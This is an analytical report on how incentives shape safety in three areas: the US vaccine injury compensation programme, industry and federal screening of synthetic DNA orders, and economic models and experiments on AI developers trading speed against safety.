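Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, people who believe that a covered vaccine has injured them must claim from a federal fund, financed by a tax on every dose, before they can sue the manufacturer. Officials of the US Court of Federal Claims, called special masters, decide the claims. Claimants do not have to prove negligence. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must appear. If a case fits the table, the special master usually presumes that the vaccine caused the injury. Otherwise, the claimant must prove that it did.

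By September 2025, the programme had received 28,673 claims and decided 25,026, 48% of them in the claimant's favour. It had paid $4.89bn in compensation. Between 2006 and 2024, it found fewer than two compensable injuries per million doses distributed. At $500,000 per injury, more than the programme's average payment, compensation would cost just under $1 a dose. Few manufacturers would leave the market over a predictable cost of that size. Lawsuits were harder to plan for, because a jury might blame a vaccine for an unrelated illness.

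The tax does little to reward safety, because a careful firm pays as much per dose as a careless one, just as reactor owners make equal payments after an accident. The Act still keeps some of the old incentive. It protects manufacturers from lawsuits over unavoidable side effects only if they prepared the vaccine properly and gave adequate warnings, so a firm that sold live virus by mistake could still have to pay. But in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that families cannot sue a manufacturer for failing to design a safer vaccine. Pressure to improve designs must therefore come mostly from regulators, doctors and rival products.

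### The system in 2026

The programme now covers 16 types of vaccine, up from six, but the law still allows only eight special masters, and claims take a long time. The $250,000 limit on compensation for a death has not changed since the programme began.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, wants the programme to cover more injuries, including autism. No credible evidence links vaccines to autism, and the programme rejected the link after examining thousands of claims. Kennedy can change the table of covered injuries only after consulting an advisory commission and allowing 180 days for public comment. In January 2026, his department dismissed half of the commission's members (The Regulatory Review's *Stress-Testing Proposals to Add Autism to the VICP* (2026)). A petition then asked him to add hundreds of injuries. In May, legal and public health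 scholars urged him to reject it because its evidence was far too weak (George Washington University's *Public Health Law and Policy Experts Urge Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr* (2026)).

The CDC also announced in January that it would stop recommending six vaccines for every child, including those against flu and hepatitis B. Bloomberg Government's *New US Vaccine Guidance for Kids Raises Risk for Injury Program* (2026) explains that this could change the programme, which covers vaccines the CDC recommends for routine use. A manufacturer whose vaccine was removed from the programme could face ordinary lawsuits again.

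Claims about COVID-19 vaccines go to a separate emergency programme, which had decided 6,827 of them by March 2026 and approved only 95. The health department planned to propose a table of COVID-19 vaccine injuries in November, with public comments closing in early 2027, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Richard H. Hughes IV Quoted in STAT News on RFK Jr.'s Plan*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act* (2026), a bill drafted in July, would instead let people claim for these vaccines under the 1986 programme. In October, the department announced a new clinic for vaccine injuries, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects, according to Alvarado's *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (2026).

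Adding autism would be a much larger change than any of these. The fund held $4.66bn in September 2025, enough for about 9,300 awards of $500,000, but far more American children than that have autism. If the fund ran out, Congress would have to raise the tax, find other money or let families bring back the lawsuits against manufacturers that the 1986 Act was meant to end.

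## Screening of orders by DNA synthesis companies

Companies that make DNA to order have had much less government supervision than vaccine makers. They sell DNA with whatever sequence a customer specifies, mostly to laboratories that study genes or develop medicines. Because some sequences come from dangerous viruses and bacteria, many companies check their orders, although no American law requires all of them to. In 2009, the two largest suppliers proposed a cheaper check than most of the industry was using. The other companies did not adopt it, and within months both firms had agreed to a stricter check.

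### What screening costs and who benefits

A company that screens its orders checks both the customer and the sequence. It confirms who the customer is, where they work and what they want the DNA for. Software compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and flags close matches. Harmless microbes share many genes with dangerous ones, so a biologist then works out whether the flagged sequence is a concern. The biologist also judges whether the customer has a good reason for the order.

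Nearly all flagged orders turn out to be legitimate. Blue Heron Biotechnology, a company near Seattle, began screening sequences after the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001. Its software flagged many orders over the following years, but its reviewers had never found a customer with malicious intent, according to *Double-Edged DNA* (Tucker, 2010).

Screening software is fairly cheap, but skilled reviewers cost more, according to *Competitive Compliance* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. One industry standard from 2009 required biologists with PhDs to spend up to two hours on some orders. *The New Self-Governance* (Maurer, 2017) calls this a significant burden for an industry whose average order cost $10,000, but a rough calculation suggests it was small. If a biologist costs $100 an hour and one order in twenty needs the full two hours, review adds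 an average of $10 per order, or 0.1% of the price. The delay may have mattered more, because a company that skips the review can start on a flagged order at once while its rival waits for the customer's answers.

Ordinary customers get the same DNA whether or not a company screens orders, so almost all the benefit of screening goes to the public. Suppose one company's screening lowers the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic by one in a million, and such an epidemic would do $1tn of damage. The public's expected gain is $1m a year. If the company has $100m to lose, it can expect to save only $100 a year, and even that assumes a court could hold it responsible. Victims would have to trace the DNA back to its supplier, as Tucker points out, and a supplier that had followed official guidelines would have a good defence.

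### The 2009 dispute over human review

By the mid-2000s, many American and European suppliers screened their orders, but their methods varied and a few firms refused to screen. Seven companies formed an international group in 2006 and worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders. The group relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive. In April 2007, five German companies founded another group, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB). Its members agreed not to compete on security, and by mid-2008 they had circulated a draft code of conduct.

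In mid-2009, DNA2.0 of California and Geneart of Germany, the two largest suppliers of synthetic genes, proposed a different standard. Software would compare every order with a list of sequences that help microbes cause disease, and no biologist would review the matches. Supporters said this would be fast and cheap. Other companies objected that it would catch less than the methods they already used.

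*Keeping genes out of terrorists' hands*, a *Nature* article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, quotes Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, who was helping to write the IASB's code. He told the journal that a company with a lower standard "can drag the industry down to a lower level". The theory of price competition predicts the same effect. If the two largest sellers stopped paying for expert review, the others might have to stop as well.

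By September, supporters of the automated check had backed off. In early November, companies met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to finish the IASB's code. Lok's *Gene-makers put forward security standards* reported at the time that the code required "a molecular biologist or similar subject matter expert" to assess flagged orders. All five IASB members adopted it, and Generay Biotech of Shanghai soon followed.

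Geneart and Blue Heron declined to sign the code because it left technical details to a group of experts who would not answer directly to the companies. DNA2.0 and Geneart had been meeting other large suppliers in secret. Two weeks after the Cambridge meeting, they joined Blue Heron, Integrated DNA Technologies and GenScript in announcing the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

The consortium's protocol also required a human expert to review flagged orders. Members had to refuse certain orders outright, report suspicious customers to the police or the FBI, and keep their records for at least eight years. Tucker found only minor differences between the two standards. The main disagreement was now about who would control the rules. Any company could help draft the IASB's code, but only the consortium's members had a say in its protocol, and smaller firms worried that the members would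 ignore their interests.

The US government published its own draft guidelines on 27 November. It had decided against binding rules, partly because they might put American suppliers at a disadvantage against foreign ones. The draft asked suppliers to check their customers, but its method for checking sequences relied entirely on software. Maurer attributes this reliance on software to heavy lobbying by the American firms.

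| Standard proposed in 2009 | Supporters | Does an expert review flagged sequences? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check | DNA2.0 and Geneart | No |
| IASB code | Five German companies, then Generay | Yes |
| Consortium protocol | Five large suppliers, including DNA2.0 and Geneart | Yes |
| Draft US guidelines | US government | No |

At a scientific workshop in January 2010, one participant warned that the government's draft could restart the race to the bottom. Companies that had wanted a cheap method would adopt the official one, and the rest would have to follow to compete. The consortium kept its own protocol, so the worst of this did not happen. But according to Maurer, the industry largely stopped working on further private standards, because many executives argued that they were already doing more than the government wanted.

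### Why the cheaper check lost

Maurer gives large customers much of the credit for screening. DNA suppliers have high fixed costs and low profit margins, so losing a large customer can ruin them, while the customer can easily switch suppliers. Large customers can therefore demand screening as well as a low price.

Demand for screening can lead every supplier to screen, even if some customers don't want it. Suppose that customers spend $100m a year on synthetic genes. A supplier has fixed costs of $5m a year and earns 20 cents on each dollar of sales before paying them, so it needs $25m of sales to break even. If customers who spend $80m insist on screening, the remaining $20m cannot support even one supplier that refuses to screen, and customers who would prefer cheaper, unscreened DNA have nobody to buy it from.

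In Maurer's theory, the threat of terrorism strengthens this effect. In most industries, the risk of an accident grows with sales. But a terrorist needs to obtain dangerous DNA only once, so a supplier takes on that risk however little it sells. The risk acts like another fixed cost, which makes the supplier even more dependent on a steady flow of orders.

The drug company AstraZeneca, one of the industry's biggest customers, sent an observer to the meeting on the IASB's code. Tucker reports that AstraZeneca already required its suppliers to follow screening guidelines. Within weeks of the meeting, two large Chinese companies said they would comply with the code. Maurer presumes they wanted to keep their access to Western markets, and to the big drug companies in particular.

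Publicity probably helped too. *Nature* had reported on a "standards war", and it observed the meeting along with several US officials. Customers and a government considering regulation would have seen any company drop expert review. The IASB also planned a seal of approval that careful companies could use in their advertising. Since large customers were unlikely to trust a seal alone, it intended to certify companies every year and considered testing them with fake orders.

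The evidence for the power of customers is weaker than this account suggests. Maurer himself says that AstraZeneca wanted suppliers to regulate themselves but carefully avoided endorsing any particular level of effort. Its influence better explains why suppliers screened at all than why they kept human experts. Geneart and Blue Heron also told Lok that they already did much of what the code required, so accepting expert review required little change. Maurer also helped write the code, so he is not a neutral source.

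Maurer's other cases suggest that this kind of pressure depends on a few dominant buyers. Three companies with 84% of American canned tuna sales agreed to buy only tuna caught by methods that spared dolphins, and dolphin deaths from fishing fell from 80,000 a year to 3,000 by 2007. Timber producers faced similar pressure from the big home improvement chains, but not from homebuilders, who compete more with one another and kept buying the cheapest wood. The thousands of university laboratories that buy DNA may behave more like homebuilders, unless somebody sets a rule for all of them.

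### How well the voluntary system has held

The consortium's five founders had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity in 2009, according to ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. The consortium has since admitted more companies, but its share was still about 80% according to a later announcement on SynBioBeta, an industry site. The new members seem only to have offset the growth of companies outside the consortium.

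A share of 80% gives less protection than it seems to, because someone who wants DNA for an attack will look for a supplier that doesn't screen. A single careless company can therefore undo the work of all the others, whereas a nuclear utility that ignores its industry's standards is mostly a danger to its own neighbours.

The consortium also supervises its members lightly. A company must demonstrate its screening before it joins, but the consortium requires no further tests, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) by the research group EBRC. A DNA company that quietly cut its spending on reviewers would therefore have much less to fear from its peers than a nuclear utility that INPO regularly inspects. *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), describes screening as inconsistent across the industry.

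In 2010, Tucker thought the system would last because companies had little to gain by leaving it. Screening was so cheap that a company could not undercut its rivals by skipping it. A company that refused to screen would also lose its best customers, and the black market was too small to support it.

Falling DNA prices have weakened this argument. The $10 of review in the earlier calculation is 0.1% of a $10,000 order but 10% of a $100 order. IFP expects companies that screen to find it harder to compete as this share grows. Better software could offset some of the increase by raising fewer false alarms. If a biologist had to review only one order in 200, review would add $1 to the average order, or 1% of a $100 order.

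Some companies now skip screening to save money. The Center for Health Security (2025), at Johns Hopkins University, wrote that these included some American companies and many abroad, and that the market favoured them, although it called the cost of screening modest. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026), a summary of a paper by Jacob Beal and Tessa Alexanian, explains that careless companies can charge less and deliver faster than careful ones. The voluntary system stopped a race to the bottom among the large suppliers in 2009, but it has not removed the incentive to skimp on screening.

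Laboratories can also make DNA in-house with a benchtop synthesiser. No supplier then sees the order, so the check has to happen in the machine or when the manufacturer sells it. The US health department recommends both, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* describes the still-strong competition from central suppliers as one of the obstacles to the machines' spread.

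### From guidelines to a purchasing rule

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes more than twenty years of American screening policy as a series of reactions to events. The health department issued guidelines in 2010 and new ones in 2023. The NSCEB (2024), a commission that advises Congress on biotechnology, noted that the guidelines were voluntary and differed from the consortium's rules, and that no law required a company to act on a worrying order.

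Governments may have left so much of the screening to companies because they saw little military danger. In *Voluntary Weapons Control*, van der Kley (2026) argues that biological weapons have been ineffective on the battlefield, so few states have much interest in regulating the technologies behind them. He thinks DNA synthesis and AI have changed the risk by making pathogens easier to design and produce.

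In April 2024, the White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* set out how suppliers should screen orders. Researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy from suppliers that followed it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Like the NIH's 1976 guidelines on genetic engineering, the framework did not cover privately funded work.

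A May 2025 executive order told federal agencies to revise or replace the framework. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a campaign group that also works on biological threats, compares the two policies in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains the new policy to research organisations.

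| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Researchers with federal life-science funding | The same |
| Proof of screening | Mostly the supplier's own word | Federal scientists verify and test the screening |
| Benchtop machines | Covers their sale | Machines must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Suppliers and screeners both report them |

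The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will write the standards and send test orders to suppliers. The test orders address the consortium's main weakness, which is that it doesn't test companies after they join. The penalties fall on buyers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university.

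The policy uses the government's money much as AstraZeneca used its own purchases. Tucker suggested using federal money this way in 2010. If laboratories with federal grants buy enough DNA, suppliers may find it simplest to screen every order. But NTI warns that companies selling only to private customers still have little reason to pay for screening. By Maurer's reasoning, the result will depend on whether those customers spend enough to sustain at least one supplier that doesn't screen.

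The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and NIST has a lot to do before then. According to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called verified screening real progress but was unsure whether NIST would get the money for it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the requirements for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace older machines but does not require it.

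California has added requirements for buyers at its state universities who receive federal life-science funding, according to the Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. The British government published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could spread screening further, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell to American customers. The Chinese suppliers seem to have decided to screen for a similar reason in 2009.

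### Why DNA makers asked for a law

In June 2026, leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening and record-keeping. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) lists scientists, security experts and former White House officials among the other signatories. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI has made screening more urgent because it may help more people design dangerous viruses.

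DNA makers that already screen orders have a commercial reason to want a law requiring screening. The preamble to the 2026 policy acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. A law covering the whole market would remove that disadvantage, since it would add little to the costs of firms that already screen and more to those of their rivals.

The companies can still be right despite that self-interest, since the public would gain from the same rule. But it also gives large companies a reason to seek rules that smaller ones cannot afford to follow. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator, among the risks of screening policy. Small suppliers had a similar worry in 2009, when the largest ones wrote the consortium's protocol in private.

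Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar have introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would require screening by every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers. It would also set up audits and send companies deceptive orders to test their screening, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Because the bill covers foreign companies that sell to Americans, it partly answers the government's 2009 objection, but American suppliers could still lose sales abroad to companies that don't screen. Another bipartisan bill would direct NIST to develop technical standards.

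The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of companies will screen both customers and orders, and 90% will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad et al., 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). The 80% target counts companies, whereas the consortium's 80% measures capacity. Meeting the target would therefore mean persuading many small suppliers to screen, and large customers may never have influenced these suppliers.

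NTI wants Congress to combine the House and Senate bills on screening and pass the result early in its next session, which begins in January 2027. Until Congress passes a law, a future administration can weaken or withdraw the 2026 policy on its own authority.

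## Models of AI developers competing on speed and safety

Checking an order costs a DNA company about $10, by the earlier estimate, while an AI developer that holds back a model for more safety work may lose its lead, which could cost it billions. Researchers have little data on how this risk affects developers' spending on safety, so most of their work uses game theory to predict what rivals will do when each one's best choice depends on what the others do. In most of these models, competition makes AI more dangerous. In some, it makes AI safer, usually because of different assumptions about who pays for an accident and whether one firm's caution can prevent it.

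### The first model of an AI race

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In its model, several teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, between 0 and μ, which reflects its talent and money. It then chooses a safety level s, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

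A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the "enmity" between teams, or how much they mind losing. A disaster gives every team 0, so it hurts them all equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. If e is 0, teams don't care who wins and none of them skimps on safety. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, only the top two matter. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, and the enmity between teams is e. The runner-up can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e), or overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ. It lets the leader win only if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader can't choose more safety than that without losing. The chance of disaster is then 1 − Δ/e, or zero if the lead is larger than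 e. Greater enmity raises the risk directly. Adding teams raises it because the top two are likely to be closer together.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's most surprising result was that information about capabilities can also raise the risk. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each of the n teams chooses s = μ/(ne), up to the maximum of 1. The table gives the average chance of disaster in both cases when e is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

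| | Capabilities unknown | Capabilities known |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% |

A leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but one that knows its rival is close behind has to cut safety sharply. On average, the second effect is larger.

This result has not held up well in richer models. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) summarises a 2022 paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues in which revealing capabilities usually lowers the risk, except in a very hostile race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

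### Why firms may race for a prize they would rather nobody won

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman took each team's capability as given. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Resources put into speed improve a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while those put into safety lower the chance of catastrophe but delay AGI.

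Splitting the same total resources among more firms makes them spend more on speed, which makes AGI more likely to end in catastrophe. A much simpler model shows why. Suppose n firms have equal budgets and each spends a fraction a on speed and the rest on safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed, its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins is 1 − a, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. Each firm then does best by choosing a = (n − 1)/(2n − 1), which is 33% with two firms, 40% with three and 44% with five. The chance of disaster is the same percentage. A single firm would spend almost everything on safety because it has no rival to beat and loses nothing by being slow, so most of the increase in risk comes from adding the first rival.

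Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found a critical number of firms, above which firms keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches AGI. Suppose a safe win is worth $100bn to a firm, and a catastrophe would cost its owners the equivalent of $200bn whoever caused it. With few firms and a 20% chance of catastrophe, a firm expects to gain $40bn from winning. With more firms and a 40% chance, it expects to lose $20bn. But it expects to lose $80bn if an equally reckless rival wins, so it still tries to win. Dziuda likewise explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they take part, "so they may as well participate".

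The critical number also determines whether extra resources make AGI safer. Giving every firm more money or chips always brings AGI sooner, but it makes catastrophe less likely below the critical number and more likely above it. This is probably because firms value delay differently in the two cases. When AGI is worth having, a rich firm that will get there soon anyway gains little from more speed, so it can spend the extra resources on safety. When firms expect AGI to harm them, going slowly postpones the harm. But if a firm's rivals become richer and faster, its caution postpones the harm by less, so it has less reason to hold back.

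Limiting developers' access to chips could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain. A government project that put safety first could also encourage private firms to be more careful. These policies are hard to apply because the critical number depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much firms would lose from it, and nobody knows either figure.

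### Subsidies and the price of computing power

Jensen and colleagues reached a similarly mixed conclusion about compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI. In their model, a firm spends X_p units of compute on performance and X_s on safety:

- performance: p = B × X_p^β
- safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

A firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total performance. Safety, s, is the odds that the firm avoids causing a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the firm is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as the system becomes more capable.

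If the firms are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a firm uses four times as much compute for both purposes. If θ is 0.5, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 41%. If θ is 1.5, they fall by 29%, because the extra safety work doesn't make up for the added danger from its systems.

Making compute cheaper for just one firm can also raise or lower safety. A small subsidy may only intensify the race, but a large enough one brings the risk close to zero, because the other firms can no longer compete and the subsidised firm can concentrate on safety. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising the most careful firm usually improves safety if that firm is much more careful than its rivals, but often lowers safety if it is only somewhat more careful.

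These results are for particular values of the exponents, and there is little evidence about how safety improves with compute in practice. The model also does not let firms leave the market, which is a serious omission when the point of a large subsidy is to make rivals give up.

### When rivals hold each other back

In all these models, firms make their choices once, whereas real developers can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race at full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. A disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, and the risk tends to grow as the gap widens. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

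Both firms could avoid all danger by "pacing", or advancing together at speed g. Whether they pace depends on how the danger of racing, λ, compares with the profit from racing. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability increases.

| Danger of racing | Result when the firms start level at the safe limit |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | They cannot sustain pacing |
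| λ between the two limits | Pacing and racing are both stable |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing is stable and all-out racing is not |

If both firms race instead of slowing down, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and both prefer the race when the danger is smaller than this. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α of growth, and when the danger is larger than that, it will slow down even if its rival does not. When the danger is between these two values, each firm does whatever it expects the other to do.

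Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. With α = 2 and β = 1, the two limits fall from 0.5 and 1 when safety advances at half of full speed to 0.1 and 0.2 when it advances at nine-tenths of full speed.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay between development and release is short enough. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studied a harsher case in which a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster. When firms also doubt each other's rationality, finding out somewhat faster can make matters worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other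 to stop first.

These models show that profit-seeking firms can restrain themselves without a regulator, as American nuclear utilities partly did after Three Mile Island. But the firms in them weigh the danger only against their own profits, so they might not slow down for a 1% yearly risk of disaster, even though that is far too large for everyone else. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety knowledge improves at the same speed whatever the firms do, so the model cannot show whether they would spend too little on it.

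### How much of the rush comes from the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate the reasons for racing and put a number on each. The model follows three labs from the point when AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. Going more slowly gives safety knowledge time to build up, so a month's delay reduces the danger. A lab accepts the delay only if the reduction is at least

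Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize, and κ is how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning it.

In Gan's baseline, a lab waits another month only if doing so would cut the cumulative hazard by at least about 8.3 percentage points. The discount rate accounts for 0.25 points of this threshold and the contest for the prize for 7.5. Another 0.50 points come from the externality, since each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint profits would require a cut of only 0.25 points.

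| Scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

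The formula is more reliable than the numbers. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half of their compute on capability research, then chose κ to produce that share. The size of the contest's effect is therefore whatever the other two forces cannot explain, not a measurement of real competition.

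The share of the risk attributed to the contest also depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the externality first, because the two forces multiply each other. The contest accounts for 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it first, and 39% if Gan removes the externality first. The average of the two is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

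Gan's model also suggests that if every lab had to use 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the racing labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%.

### A model in which competition increases safety investment

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studied competition for customers among firms that buy access to a language model from the same provider and use it in their own products. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gave a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency would lose reputation or be fined.

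Both the provider and the firms can reduce such accidents by paying for more safety training. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is a + b/n^β, where n is the amount of safety data behind its version of the model, b is the cost of having too little, and β is how quickly more data helps. If λ is now the price of data, each firm aims for

n = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

and buys whatever the provider has not already supplied. A is how much profit the firm loses when its costs rise. Competition makes A larger, because a firm with higher costs loses customers to its rivals. Compared with firms that coordinate to maximise the whole industry's profit, competing firms have an A that is (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times as large, where m is the number of firms and γ is how similar their products are, from 0 to 1.

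If γ is 0.5 and β is 1, two competing firms each aim for 15% more safety data than they would if they coordinated, and five firms each aim for 53% more. Travel agencies spend the extra money partly to win business from each other. This doesn't benefit the industry as a whole, but it makes the chatbots safer.

Each firm still sets a lower safety target when more firms enter the market, because it sells less and so has less to gain from lower costs. Going from two firms to five in the same example cuts each firm's target by 17%. The target rises relative to the coordinated level only because that level falls more, by 37.5%. With five firms, the target is also about 3% below the level that would be best for firms and consumers together, even before counting the harm that accidents do to consumers.

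The provider may invest too little in safety because its safety training helps every firm that uses the model, but it recovers only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates. If it has many customers, it may still invest so much that they make no safety investments of their own. A minimum safety standard would raise investment, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

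Tsoy's result is convincing for the errors it covers, such as toxic language and bad advice, because the firms that make these errors bear the consequences. Tsoy excludes catastrophes. In the main model, competition makes the AI developer's customer firms safer. The model has only one developer, so it does not test what happens when developers compete with each other.

### Experiments with people and language models

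In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people recruited online acted as rival companies. The game was based on the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which safe development is slower and more expensive.

In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also earned more points. From the fifth round onwards, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or each got 50 if they tied. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

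The last column of the table shows results calculated for a nine-round game, the expected length. Two players who always chose Safe would each get 59 points.

| Maximum risk | Players analysed | Unsafe choices after round one | Expected points each if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 7 |

Players took many risks even when they were likely to lose almost everything by doing so. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% version after seeing the early results.

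Players had roughly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

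The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it cannot show that competition made people less careful. Each player's setback hurt only that player, whereas in most of the race models a disaster hurts everyone.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Most of the models also behaved much more uniformly than people did. In games with three to five players, adding players had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe.

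These results are weak evidence of how AI companies would behave. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. A language model can therefore produce a plausible series of moves without understanding how they affect the game.

### Why the models disagree

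Tsoy's firms and Gan's labs both try to take business from their rivals. In Tsoy's model, a firm does this by having fewer accidents, because it pays for its own accidents. In Gan's model, a lab does it by arriving earlier, and it shares the cost of a disaster with everyone else. Merchant reactor owners were in a similar position to Tsoy's firms when they paid for their own outages. An AI developer could be in both positions at once. It might work hard to stop its chatbot giving bad advice, because it is competing for customers, while rushing the tests for dangers that have not yet driven any customers away. Competition would then improve catastrophic safety only to the extent that the work that prevents everyday failures also prevents catastrophic ones.

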